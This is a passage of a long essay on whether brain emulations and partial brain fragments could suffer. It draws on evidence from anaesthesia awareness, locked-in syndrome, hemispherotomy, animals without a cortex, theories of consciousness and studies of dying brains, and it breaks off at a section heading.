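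Kate Bainbridge, an English teacher, described a worse experience. In 1997, her brain responded to photographs of faces while she was unresponsive. After she recovered, she wrote that nobody had explained her treatment to her, that having her airway suctioned was terrifying, and that she had tried to die by holding her breath.

### Life with locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually after a stroke at the front of the brainstem. Most can still blink and move their eyes up and down, and they use these movements to spell out words. Their accounts are much more positive than those of patients who wake during surgery.

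In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of members of a French association for locked-in patients. Of the 65 people who gave usable answers, 47 (72 percent) said they were happy. The review *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that 82 percent were satisfied with their personal relationships, but that 58 percent wouldn't want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped and 7 percent wished for euthanasia.

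The team invited 168 people, but most gave no usable answer. The share of those invited who were happy could therefore be anywhere from 28 percent, if all the missing people were unhappy, to 89 percent, if they were all happy. Unhappy people may well be less willing to fill in a questionnaire, particularly when they need a carer's help to do it. People who had died or had never joined an association could not take part.

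A survey by Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed 39 patients from 2007 to 2013. Quality of life stayed the same or improved in nearly three quarters of them, and the severity of their disability in 2007 didn't predict their quality of life six years later. This suggests many people adapt and stay adapted, although the survey could include only those who survived.

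*Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* uses such findings to argue that outsiders' intuitions about life after a brain injury are unreliable, and that covertly aware patients may not be suffering terribly. The warning about intuition is fair, but a locked-in patient who can spell out messages is much better off than someone whose awareness nobody has discovered. Even patients who can communicate often don't report pain. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 people had pain, and most of those 25 hadn't told clinical staff.

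### Why some people cope

Pain makes being paralysed worse, but it can't explain most of the difference. In NAP5, 17 of the 22 patients with both pain and paralysis were distressed, yet far more people blamed their distress on the paralysis than on the pain. One patient with both said that the pain was unpleasant but the paralysis wasn't very worrying, because patients were "supposed to be paralysed during the operation".

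That patient's remark suggests that understanding what is happening matters a great deal. Another patient received a muscle relaxant before the anaesthetic by mistake and feared a fatal stroke. The anaesthetist immediately said, "I know what's happening and I can fix it", and the patient had flashbacks for only two or three days. Pandit, Wang and Andrade also cite studies in which informed volunteers found paralysis itself tolerable, though being unable to breathe still tended to distress them.

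Warning patients about awareness before surgery may help them less than explaining what is happening while they are aware. Beddoes, a trainee anaesthetist, points out that the few NAP5 patients with a record of such a warning were no less distressed than the others. There were too few of them to support a firm conclusion, and a sentence on a consent form is easy to forget. If an emulation can hear, a voice that keeps explaining the situation would protect it better than anything the original person learned before the scan.

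The effects of being able to communicate and having time to adapt are hard to separate, because locked-in people in the surveys usually had both. Bruno's team found that people who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. The early weeks may be much worse. In 2005 Steven Laureys and colleagues wrote that doctors took about two and a half months on average to recognise the condition, and that relatives were often the first to notice.

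An emulation that can't form lasting memories would have trouble adapting to its paralysis, however long it ran, and might discover it again and again. Clive Wearing, an English musician who lost almost all ability to form new memories in 1985, filled his diaries with entries saying that he had just woken up for the first time. But such amnesia isn't always distressing. Henry Molaison, the best-known patient with a similar loss, was usually placid.

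### How an emulation could lose its outputs

The most direct fault is a break between the motor neurons and the virtual muscles. A partial scan might stop at the neck, or software might fail to match output neurons with the muscles they controlled. If the emulation can still feel its body, its experience is close to waking under a muscle relaxant. The effect is the same if the body simulation freezes, even when the brain model and its output connections are working.

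Developers might skip the virtual mouth and use a software decoder to turn activity in the speech areas directly into text, but a failure of the decoder could be harder to spot. If it stopped working, the emulation might feel itself speaking while the screen stayed blank. If the decoder used a language model to fill in gaps, it might instead produce fluent, cheerful sentences that the emulation never intended.

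In 2009 newspapers reported that Rom Houben, a Belgian whom doctors had thought vegetative for 23 years, was typing messages with a helper supporting his hand. Researchers later showed him objects while the helper was out of the room, and the typed answers were wrong. The helper had been writing the messages without realising it. A language model used to decode an emulation's activity could also produce the messages itself. Developers could test for this by showing the emulation a picture that the language model has no access to and asking what it is.

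A difference in speed can also make conversation impossible. If an emulation runs at $k$ times normal speed, then a delay of $t_{\text{real}}$ outside feels like

$$t_{\text{felt}} = k\,t_{\text{real}}$$

If a developer takes 30 seconds to type a reply, an emulation running at 100 times normal speed experiences a 50-minute wait. If it had just asked for help, it would probably conclude that nobody was there.

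An emulation running at one six-hundredth of normal speed has the reverse problem. It would hear a one-second word as a click lasting under two milliseconds. Its own three-second cry for help would take half an hour to emerge, so a developer who watched for five minutes would see half a second of it and might think the emulation was inactive. Software can solve both problems by stretching or compressing sound to match the listener's speed, and by slowing a fast emulation while someone composes an answer.

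### What developers could read directly

Doctors can measure an unresponsive patient's brain activity only coarsely, but developers could record every neuron in an emulation, which would make output faults much easier to find. Software could check for these faults without a theory of consciousness, by comparing the commands leaving the motor cortex with the virtual body's movements and raising an alarm if strong commands repeatedly produced no movement.

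The emulation could also answer questions by changing its neural activity. In 2022 Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues reported that a man with motor neurone disease, who had lost even voluntary control of his eyes, had learned to spell by raising and lowering the firing rate of neurons near an implant. He managed about one letter a minute, and some of his messages explained how to position him comfortably. An emulation with fixed synapses might be unable to learn this skill, so it would be safer to ask it to imagine playing tennis or walking around its home. The volunteer could practise both tasks before the scan while researchers recorded the activity, so that the developers would know what to look for.

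Repeating a question would help if the signal is noisy. Suppose software identifies a yes or no correctly 75 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. If the developers ask the same question 15 times and take the majority answer, they will be right about 98 percent of the time. They would need to allow for an emulation that can't keep track of what it is being asked after a few questions.

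Even a complete recording of an emulation's neural activity might not show whether it is in distress, because nobody has found a pattern that reliably identifies distress in every healthy person, let alone in a damaged copy. Monitors designed for patients may also give misleading readings. Pandit cites a study in which the bispectral index, a score that anaesthetists calculate from the EEG, fell as low as 44 in awake volunteers given a muscle relaxant, which is a normal value for someone unconscious in surgery. The score probably depends partly on electrical activity from muscles, which an emulation might not have.

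A failed imagery test would not show that the emulation felt nothing, since most of Bodien's visibly responsive patients failed too. An emulation might be unable to hear the instructions or too confused to follow them, and an emulated mouse could never follow them. For a mouse, developers could check for blocked movement commands and for activity in the circuits behind pain and fear, and stop the run if either persisted.

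## Whether isolated parts of a brain can suffer

An emulation that has lost its outputs may still contain a whole brain, but many of the first emulations will contain only parts of one, because researchers will run whatever parts they have scanned or are able to simulate. People already run parts of brain models for practical reasons. To measure how CerebroSim's speed depends on the number of nodes, or computers, running it, Feng and colleagues ran the whole model, half of it and a quarter of it. The whole model needs at least 4,608 of the supercomputer's nodes, while the quarter ran on as few as 576. To test memory use, they also ran less than 1 percent of the model's regions on 144 nodes.

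For measuring speed, it hardly matters which regions a fragment contains. For suffering, it may matter more than how large the fragment is.

### Size and organisation

A quarter of CerebroSim's neurons would be about 21 billion, more than the 16 billion in a human cortex. But the number of neurons is a poor guide to consciousness. The cerebellum has about four fifths of the brain's neurons. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without one, who walked unsteadily and slurred her speech but was plainly conscious. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, objects that researchers have discounted the cerebellum, although its functions also correlate with consciousness. That may be right, but a region can influence experience without being necessary for it.

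CyberChild, a simulated infant, is at the opposite extreme, with very few neurons but many connected regions. According to Gamez (2008), these include the hippocampus, the amygdala and parts of the thalamus and cortex, with connections based on real anatomy. Each region has only 20 units. The infant can hear, feel touch, cry, lift a bottle and tense its bladder. It "dies" if its blood sugar reaches zero, and can survive only by communicating its needs to a human operator. Cotterill (2003) explains in *CyberChild* that the infant's pain receptors respond when its stomach is nearly empty and its blood sugar is low, when its bladder is full, and when its nappy is left unchanged.

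Cotterill hoped to find signs of consciousness in the infant's behaviour and in its ability to acquire new reflexes. He had seen none by 2003, but he knew of no fundamental reason why consciousness couldn't develop.

CyberChild has needs, a body and a signal that its maker labelled pain. But its regions can't represent much. Each unit is either on or off, and about half the units in a region are on at any time. With exactly half on, a region has

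$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

possible patterns, fewer than there are combinations of four letters. The amygdala of CyberChild could register that something is wrong, but hardly the difference between dread and irritation. If organisation were all that mattered, CyberChild would still be a greater worry than a quarter of CerebroSim, which has millions of times as many neurons but random connections. More likely, suffering needs both the right organisation and a good deal of detail within it, and neither model has both.

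### Islands of awareness

Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, ask whether brain tissue can be conscious with no link to the world. They define an island of awareness as a stream of experience that isn't shaped by sensory input and can't be expressed through movement. A covertly aware patient is less isolated, because the patient can still hear a doctor's request to imagine playing tennis. If a fragment of an emulation were conscious and had no virtual body, it would be an island of awareness.

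Some patients with severe Guillain–Barré syndrome come close to having an isolated brain. In this syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves that connect the brain and spinal cord with the body. Patients with the worst cases lose all movement and much of their sensation, and can look brain-dead. Bayne and colleagues report that many patients have vivid dreams and intense hallucinations, and that some who recover remember having been conscious while completely paralysed. A brain can therefore stay conscious for some time with very little contact with the body. But these patients have whole brains, so their experience doesn't show whether part of a brain could be conscious.

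### A hemisphere cut off from the rest

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by disconnecting a damaged hemisphere from the brainstem, the thalamus and the other hemisphere. They leave it in the skull with its blood supply intact. This operation, called a hemispherotomy, stops seizures from spreading. Afterwards the child talks, plays and feels pain using the other hemisphere, so a person can suffer with only half a cortex and its connections to the lower brain. Finding out whether the isolated half feels anything is much harder.

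Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, looked for an answer in EEG recordings from ten awake children. Seven had had a whole hemisphere disconnected, and three had lost the connections of a large area at the back of one. The team compared recordings from before the operation with others made between seven months and nearly three years after it. Their main measure was the spectral exponent $\beta$, which describes how quickly the power of brain waves falls as their frequency $f$ rises:

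$$P(f) \propto f^{\,\beta}$$

If the exponent $\beta$ is −2, waves of 10 cycles a second have a hundredth of the power of waves of 1 cycle a second. If it is −3, they have a thousandth. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics, but stays close to waking values in people dreaming under ketamine.

In all ten children, the exponent of the isolated cortex fell after surgery and was lower than on the other side. The team compared these exponents with recordings from 44 healthy children, awake and asleep. On average, the exponent of the isolated cortex was between those of the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep, while the connected hemisphere was awake. Nine of the ten isolated areas had exponents outside the range of the healthy children when awake.

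The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the opposite side, yet it showed no significant slowing. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the slowing is the loss of input from below the cortex. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* supports this, reporting that split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have lost their direct connections to each other but are still connected to the brainstem, do not sleep on one side at a time.

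This is fairly good evidence that the isolated cortex usually feels nothing, but it isn't conclusive. In one large survey, people woken from the deepest sleep reported no experience about 70 percent of the time, but they often did report something. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, are conscious despite having very large slow waves. Nineteen scalp electrodes could also miss a small patch of waking activity.

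Brain scans point less clearly to unconsciousness. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 people who had had the operation, looking for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active together when people daydream or remember. Only eight isolated hemispheres had enough undamaged cortex to analyse, but in those, activity in the regions still rose and fell together as it does in healthy people. The usual opposition between this network and other areas was weaker. An earlier study, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020), also found organised networks, but concluded that the operation leads to a lower level of consciousness.

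Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Colombo and colleagues point out that it can persist in coma, deep sleep and anaesthesia. The EEG results should count for more because they distinguish waking from deep sleep much better.

Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, raise a deeper objection to any such measure. Researchers set the threshold for consciousness by comparing a measure with what people say or do, and an isolated hemisphere can't do either. Some measures also work for dreamers and people on ketamine, who were cut off from the world at the time and reported their experiences later. This only partly answers the objection, because those people had whole brains.

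Researchers could disconnect one hemisphere of an emulation for a simulated minute, reconnect it and immediately ask what the emulation remembered, which no surgeon can do with a biological brain. A detailed memory of that minute would be strong evidence that the isolated hemisphere had experiences, provided that the memory matched activity recorded there. The absence of a memory would prove little, especially if the emulation can't form lasting memories. The test might also be frightening.

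### Why an emulated hemisphere could be worse off

A living hemisphere that has been isolated is probably in a sleep-like state because it no longer receives arousing chemicals from the brainstem. Bayne and colleagues suggest that replacing the missing input, for instance by stimulating the hemisphere's neurons, might restore some form of consciousness. The builders of an emulated hemisphere could replace that input by accident if they fit the emulation to recordings from a waking brain, because the effects of the chemicals may then be built in.

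Whether this would work depends on what the brainstem contributes. It may only switch the cortex on, in which case anything else with the same effect will do. Or it may be part of what is conscious, in which case no cortex could feel anything without it, even if the cortex's activity looked awake. Bayne and colleagues add that the answer could differ between structures. The brainstem's arousal systems might only be a switch, while parts of the thalamus that connect distant cortical areas might be indispensable.

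### Two hemispheres, one brainstem

Split-brain surgery cuts the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, and leaves both connected to the body. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga showed that information could then reach one hemisphere and not the other. When they flashed a word to a patient's right hemisphere, the left hand could pick out the matching object while the patient, who usually spoke with the left hemisphere, said there had been no word.

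In 1979 Sperry and two colleagues reported that the right hemispheres of two split-brain patients recognised photographs of themselves and their families and reacted with suitable emotion. The speaking hemisphere couldn't name the picture, but it seemed to pick up the mood, probably through the brainstem. This is a hint that feelings depend less on the cortex than knowledge does. It is still unclear whether a split-brain patient is one conscious subject or two. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues found that two patients could indicate whether and where a shape had appeared on either side, whichever hand they answered with, and concluded that each patient's consciousness had stayed whole.

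An emulation could lose its corpus callosum if a section of brain tissue tore, or if split errors broke up long axons in the reconstruction. If its developers then asked whether it was in pain, only the hemisphere that controls speech would answer. To check both hemispheres, they could show the question to each one separately and ask for an answer from each hand.

### Animals and children without a cortex

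Merker (2007) argues in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* that the basic capacity for experience lies in the upper brainstem and neighbouring structures, and that the cortex supplies more elaborate things to be conscious of. In his account, an animal has to settle together what to attend to, what to do and what it needs most. He thinks consciousness is the arrangement that brings these three together, and that the circuits for it lie between the roof of the midbrain and the base of the forebrain. Breathing, for example, needs no attention until something blocks the airway. The animal then has to act at once, and a powerful feeling of suffocation takes over.

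Part of his evidence comes from surgery. The neurosurgeons Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper removed large areas of cortex from epilepsy patients under local anaesthetic, talking to them throughout. They drew on 750 operations and were struck that patients stayed conscious even as they removed the tissue. This shows that no single one of those areas is essential to consciousness, but not that a person could lose all of them and stay conscious.

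Animals can behave coherently without a cortex. Rats that have recovered from its removal stand, climb, groom, play, swim and defend themselves, and a casual visitor might notice nothing wrong. They can mate, and females that lost their cortex at birth can raise pups. On several learning tests they do as well as intact rats.

The human evidence comes mainly from hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cortex before birth. In 1999 Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four children with little or no cortex who could tell familiar people from strangers, preferred certain music, and showed emotions that fitted the situation, although doctors have often assumed that children with hydranencephaly are vegetative. Merker concludes that such children are conscious. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* points out that if he is right, doctors can't assume these children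 need no pain relief during invasive procedures.

One good objection is that many of these children have remnants of cortex, which may do more than their size suggests. Another is that being awake is different from having experiences. In *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, Coenen (2007) draws this distinction while accepting that the midbrain is crucial for being awake. Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome seems to show that a patient can be awake and have no experiences. Still, a child who greets her mother differently from a stranger is doing more than staying awake, and the safest reading is that she probably feels something.

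It is much less clear that an emulated brainstem would. These children's brains grew without a cortex and had years to adapt. Adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides usually enter a vegetative state. Merker's explanation is that the damage also disrupts brainstem circuits that had come to rely on input from the cortex. A brainstem emulated from an adult would lack the same input, and with fixed synapses it could never recover as the rats did. So even if Merker is right about the children, an adult's brainstem running alone might be awake but feel nothing. Developers could change that by supplying the missing input artificially.

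### Rage and pain without a feeling subject

In 1928 the physiologist Philip Bard described cats from which he had removed the cortex and much of the tissue beneath it. They hissed, arched their backs, lashed their tails and unsheathed their claws at a light touch or without provocation. The display disappeared if he also removed the back of the hypothalamus, a small region just above the brainstem. Researchers named it sham rage because they assumed, though nobody had shown it, that an animal without a cortex couldn't feel angry.

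Charles Sherrington and Robert Woodworth had already gone further in 1904. They cut through cats' midbrains, which separated everything above the cut from the body. When they then stimulated a nerve in a way that would hurt an intact cat, the animal still bared its teeth and cried out, using tissue below the cut. Merker's account gives a reason to treat these cats differently from Bard's. Bard's cats kept most of the circuits that Merker considers essential for experience, while the 1904 cut disconnected many of them from the face and voice.

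People can tell us more directly that their behavior doesn't always match their feelings. After some strokes, patients cry when they aren't sad, or cry far more than they feel like crying. When the spinal cord is completely severed, a person's foot may still jerk away from a pinprick that the person doesn't feel. In 1998 James Grau and colleagues found that the isolated spinal cords of rats could learn to keep a leg raised if that prevented shocks. An emulated pain pathway might therefore withdraw a virtual limb, and even learn to avoid injury, without anyone feeling pain.

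Stillness is poor evidence that an isolated part of a brain feels nothing. An isolated cortex has no way to cry out, yet it might be in much greater distress than a spinal cord that makes a leg kick. A better sign of felt pain is that a pain signal affects many different decisions, for example when an animal gives up food it wants in order to avoid a shock. But a fragment that can't make such choices would fail this test even if it felt pain.

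### Revived pig brains and organoids

In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues partly revived the brains of pigs that had been dead for up to four hours. They pumped a blood substitute through the brains for several hours, which restored circulation and some of the cells' normal functions. Some synapses were active, but the team found no sign of coordinated activity across the brain, probably in part because the fluid contained a drug to suppress neural activity. They had also prepared anaesthetics and cooling in case organised activity appeared.

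The experiment shows that much of a brain's machinery can survive the animal's death, though it gives no evidence of experience. Bayne and colleagues ask what would happen at body temperature without the drug. If organised activity returned, a whole brain might be conscious with no body. It would have both the cortex, which some theories of consciousness require, and the brainstem, which rival theories require. Developers of emulations could take the same precaution as the experimenters by deciding in advance which patterns of activity should end a run and having software stop it.

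Brain organoids, by contrast, have never belonged to an animal. Researchers grow these small clumps of tissue from stem cells, and some produce electrical waves that partly resemble those of premature babies. According to Discover, the law professor Hank Greely worries that suffering in such tissue would be hard to recognise because it has no body with which to express pain.

Distress seems unlikely in current organoids, because they lack the overall layout of a brain and no experience has given their signals meaning. A piece of an emulated adult cortex may be no larger than an organoid, but its connections are copied from a person with a lifetime's experience of pain and fear. The low risk in organoids therefore doesn't show that the risk is low for that piece of cortex.

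### What the theories imply for fragments

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious only when a burst of activity spreads between the front and the back of the cortex and makes it available to the whole system. A complete cortex could meet this condition if it were awake, but a brainstem or a pain pathway alone couldn't, so its pain signals would stay unconscious. According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the brain represents itself as being in it, which would probably also rule out the brainstem and the pain pathway.

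Integrated information theory sets no minimum size, so any fragment with a Φ above zero has some experience. A pathway in which signals only travel forwards has a Φ of zero, so a simple pain relay would feel nothing, while a patch of cortex with many loops might feel something. The patch could experience a blank expanse rather than pain.

| Theory | Cortex alone | Upper brainstem alone | Pain pathway alone | Any of these on an ordinary computer |
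|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Conscious if awake and intact | Not conscious | Not conscious | No difference |
| Integrated information | Conscious to some degree | Depends on Φ | Little or nothing if signals run one way | Next to nothing |
| Merker's account | Not conscious | Conscious | Not conscious without the upper brainstem | Not settled by the theory |

The last column assumes the simulation is accurate. Integrated information theory isn't the only theory that denies consciousness to ordinary computers. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that consciousness depends on physical processes that no algorithm can reproduce, which would rule out every digital simulation. Gamez finds his theory far from convincing. Seth's view that feeling is rooted in a living body makes it unlikely that a program could suffer, but doesn't rule it out. Some philosophers hold that consciousness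 extends beyond the brain into the body and its surroundings. They would say that an isolated fragment has no experiences, whatever it was made of, but they might answer differently if it had a virtual body.

The theories that allow digital suffering disagree about which part of the brain matters. Leaving out only the brainstem or only the cortex reduces the risk on one theory but may do nothing on another, so neither would be enough for a developer who wanted to be safe on all of them.

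### Bostrom on fractions of an experience

A fragment might also raise a question about the quantity of experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or one, and concludes that they have two. If there were only one, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, which he finds very implausible. He also points out that an infinite universe would probably contain every possible brain state somewhere, so if identical brains shared one experience, nobody could ever cause new pain. The earlier estimate of suffering multiplied by the number of runs, so it depends on Bostrom's conclusion whenever the runs are identical.

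Bostrom then imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind. Someone splits every wire and component lengthwise with an insulating sheet until there are two separate computers doing the same thing. The second experience must begin somewhere along the way, and when it begins depends on how the splitting is done:

- If engineers insulate one region at a time, nothing happens at first, because a single logic gate is too simple to have experiences. Once a large enough part runs separately for long enough, that part of the experience exists twice. The test is whether the part would have been conscious on its own.
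- If they put a leaky sheet through the whole machine and gradually make it less leaky, no part separates before the rest. Bostrom argues that the number of experiences then rises smoothly from one to two, so that at some point there might be 1.78 of them.

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to unreliable components. Suppose that each logic gate usually gives the right output but sometimes gives a wrong one, and that by luck a whole run has no errors. Perfect gates would produce one experience, while gates that ignore their inputs would produce none, because they gave the right sequence only by coincidence. Bostrom sees no plausible point in between at which the experience would suddenly vanish, so he suggests that its quantity declines as the gates become less reliable, perhaps to 0.85. The pain would feel exactly the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one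 person suffers than when two do.

This gives little reason to discount the suffering of a faulty emulation. The argument concerns runs that come out right by luck, and these almost never happen. If each gate is right 99 percent of the time, the chance that a million operations in a row are all right is

$$0.99^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{-4365}$$

An emulation needs far more operations than that for a single moment of experience. With gates this bad it would go wrong almost at once, and the question would be what the faulty activity feels like. Real processors make so few errors that any discount would be negligible. Living synapses often fail to release their transmitter when a spike arrives, and nobody thinks this makes a toothache matter half as much. If this randomness is part of what the brain computes, the same would be true of an emulation that copied it.

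The argument about splitting has more practical consequences, because engineers sometimes protect a calculation by running it on three machines and accepting the majority's answer. On Bostrom's reasoning, if the machines compared and corrected their states after every time step of 0.1 milliseconds, there would be only one experience, because none would run separately for long enough to have its own. If they compared states only once a simulated minute, there would be three experiences. The precaution could then triple the suffering in every run, and frequent comparison would avoid that.

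### The fragments that deserve most concern

Half an emulated brain with its brainstem attached deserves as much care as a whole one. Children with only one working hemisphere are people in every sense, and under both cortical and subcortical theories of consciousness, a half-brain with a brainstem is conscious.

The sleep-like hemispheres in Colombo's patients are not a good reason to rank a cortex without a brainstem far lower if the emulation's parameters come from a waking brain. Such a cortex could keep the original person's memories and understand that something was badly wrong. It might lack the midbrain circuits that produce terror, which is some reason to expect less intense distress, but it would still have the insula and other cortical areas involved in pain.

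An upper brainstem without a cortex is less likely to be conscious, especially if it comes from an adult. If it is conscious, its experience could be very bad, because it has circuits for fear, pain and suffocation but little that could put those feelings in context. A fragment that also includes the thalamus and hypothalamus would be more worrying than a bare midbrain. Spinal cords, isolated pain relays, cerebellums and small patches of cortex are much less worrying, even if they make a virtual body kick or grimace.

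The risk is easiest to avoid in tests like those Feng's team ran. To measure computing speed, developers need a network with realistic numbers of neurons, connections and spikes, but not wiring copied from a real brain. They can shuffle the connections of an accurate emulation before timing it, and keep the accurate version for experiments that need it.

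## Crashes, halts and the dying brain

Every emulation eventually stops, either because its developers end the run or because something breaks. Brains usually die in stages as their energy supply fails, and some people who have come close to death remember bliss or terror. Whether an emulation could go through anything similar depends on what its neurons compute just before it stops.

### Five ways to stop

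If the operators halt a simulation between time steps, each neuron's last step is a normal one. A pause is the same, except that the software also saves a checkpoint.

The checkpoint has to include spikes that haven't arrived yet. In CerebroSim, the simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, Feng and colleagues report spike delays of 76 steps on average and 354 at most. If each step lasted 0.1 milliseconds and the checkpoint left these spikes out, some neurons would miss input for up to 35 milliseconds after a restart. Most emulations would probably recover, but one already close to falling silent might not recover.

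A crash can interrupt a step after the computer has updated some neurons but not others. If the state in memory is also lost, the operators have to go back to the last checkpoint, and the emulation loses everything it has experienced since then. It can't notice the crash, because noticing would take further steps.

Machines can also fail one at a time. In most simulators this stops the whole run, because the machines wait for one another at every step, but engineers could design a simulator that carries on without the failed ones. CerebroSim spreads 86 billion neurons over 18,432 machines, so each failure would remove an average of

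$$\frac{86{,}000{,}000{,}000}{18{,}432} \approx 4.7 \text{ million}$$

neurons, or about 0.005 percent of the total. The remaining neurons would go on computing normal steps with less and less input.

The effect of each failure depends on which neurons share a machine. CerebroSim's neurons average about 1,160 incoming synapses each. If the software scattered neurons across the machines at random, losing one machine would deprive only about one in 16 surviving neurons of an input, and the emulation probably wouldn't notice. If neighbouring neurons shared a machine, three machines could hold an entire amygdala, and losing one machine would resemble a small stroke.

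Finally, a numerical error can spread. Computers represent the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero, with a value called NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron whose voltage is NaN stops firing, because the computer never counts NaN as above the threshold. But if the model includes gap junctions, through which neurons directly affect one another's voltage, each faulty neuron passes NaN to its neighbours at the next step, and they stop firing too.

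Some errors cause wild activity first. Suppose an ion channel settles with a time constant $\tau$, and the simulator uses the simplest method with steps of length $h$. Each step multiplies any error by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\tau}$$

If $h$ is 0.1 milliseconds and $\tau$ is 0.04 milliseconds, the factor is −1.5, so the error changes sign and grows by half at every step. After 20 steps, or two simulated milliseconds, it is more than 3,000 times its original size. The neuron may fire erratically until its values become too large for the computer to store.

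### What happens when a brain loses its blood supply

People lose consciousness within seconds when blood stops reaching the brain. *Between life and death*, a review of research on dying brains, describes an unethical experiment in which researchers compressed the arteries supplying the brains of prisoners and people with schizophrenia. The subjects' eyes became fixed and their vision narrowed within five to seven seconds. Their heads dropped about a second later.

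*Terminal Spreading Depolarization and Electrical Silence in Death of Human Cerebral Cortex* (Dreier, Major and colleagues, 2018) reports recordings from the cortex of nine dying patients. All had devastating brain injuries and already had electrodes in or on the cortex when their families agreed to end life support. In eight of them, electrical activity stopped at all the electrodes at about the same time. The ninth patient's cortex was already silent because of a barbiturate.

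A wave called spreading depolarisation followed 13 to 266 seconds after the silence. Neurons use energy to keep different concentrations of charged particles inside and outside the cell. When the energy runs out, these differences collapse, and the collapse spreads through the cortex. In one patient, the wave started before the circulation stopped and silenced tissue that was still active.

Neurons can still recover during the initial silence. Dreier and colleagues explain that the cells seem to shut down early to save energy. Injury begins only after the wave, and even the wave is reversible if blood flow returns soon enough.

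A brief form of spreading depolarisation probably causes migraine aura, in which people may see shimmering zigzags or lose part of their vision. This suggests a wave of failing neurons needn't be agonising. But aura occurs in an otherwise healthy brain, and nobody knows whether a dying person perceives the final wave.

### Surges of fast activity

The cortex sometimes becomes more active before its activity stops. *Surge of neurophysiological coherence and connectivity in the dying brain* (2013), by Jimo Borjigin and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the researchers stopped rats' hearts. Within 30 seconds, gamma rhythms, which are faster than about 25 cycles a second, surged above their level in waking rats. Activity also became highly coordinated across distant brain regions, a pattern many researchers associate with consciousness.

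Greyson, Kelly and Dunseath (2013) doubt that the surge in the rats' brains explains near-death experiences, because every rat had it but only 10 to 20 percent of people report such an experience after a cardiac arrest. That isn't a strong objection, since people could have had experiences and forgotten them. But the recordings can't show that the rats felt anything.

Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues (2023), in *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations*, looked for the same pattern in four comatose patients whose doctors had removed their ventilators. Gamma power surged in two of them, reaching up to 391 times its earlier level in some areas. Connections also strengthened in a region towards the back of the brain that is active when people dream. None of the four survived, so nobody could ask what they had experienced.

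The two patients without surges had only large, slow waves and then a flat line. Both patients with surges had a history of seizures. Xu's team saw no seizure in the last hours of these patients' recordings, but scalp electrodes can miss activity deep in the brain. In *Do not go gently into that good night*, Koch (2023) considers seizure-like activity a serious alternative explanation for the surges, because a lack of oxygen upsets the balance between excitation and inhibition. He would be more confident that the surges reflect experience if healthy people also had them in unusual states, such as on high doses of psychedelics.

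### Near-death experiences and fainting

The best evidence about feelings comes from survivors, but few people survive a cardiac arrest. In the AWARE-II study, Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues (2023, *AWAreness during REsuscitation*) followed 567 people whose hearts had stopped in hospital. Of these, 53 survived, and 28 of them completed interviews. Eleven of the 28 had memories that suggested consciousness. Six described a transcendent experience of death, three had dreamlike experiences, and two remembered coming round during resuscitation itself.

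The team also played sounds and displayed images during resuscitation. One survivor identified the sound and nobody identified the image, so it is hard to tell when most of the remembered experiences occurred. Some brain recordings looked normal as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, although only 85 of the 567 patients had their brain activity recorded, according to NYU Langone. Chest compressions move some blood to the brain, so the result doesn't show that a brain can be conscious without blood flow.

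Estimates of how many near-death experiences are unpleasant vary widely. *Explanation of near-death experiences* cites a study in which 11 of 55 people described negative ones. *Migraine aura, a predictor of near-death experiences in a crowdsourced study* (Kondziella, Olsen and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,037 people online and found that 81 had had an experience that met a standard definition of near-death experience. Among those who did not call it neutral, 49 percent found it pleasant and 51 percent unpleasant. An earlier survey, *Prevalence of near-death experiences in people with and without REM sleep intrusion*, gave a similar result, with 53 percent pleasant.

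The surveys included events that only felt life-threatening, which may explain some of the difference. A driver who narrowly avoids a crash has time to be frightened, while someone whose heart stops faints within seconds. People may also be reluctant to talk about disturbing experiences, so older studies may have missed some.

Fainting is easier to study than dying because people wake up and can describe it. In *Syncope*, Lempert, Bauer and Schmidt (1994) tried to make 59 healthy volunteers faint by having them breathe rapidly, stand up and strain. Forty-two lost consciousness, for about 12 seconds on average, and 38 of the 42 jerked while unconscious. The jerking could easily have alarmed an observer, yet in a companion report many volunteers described visions and a feeling of peace. Violent movements in a failing emulation therefore wouldn't prove that it was in distress.

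PsyPost's *Scientists use fainting to uncover new insights into the neuroscience of consciousness* describes a more recent experiment in which people also had euphoric, dreamlike episodes while fainting. The episodes seemed to be linked to slow brain waves, so slow waves don't guarantee that a person feels nothing.

### Whether an emulation would go through this

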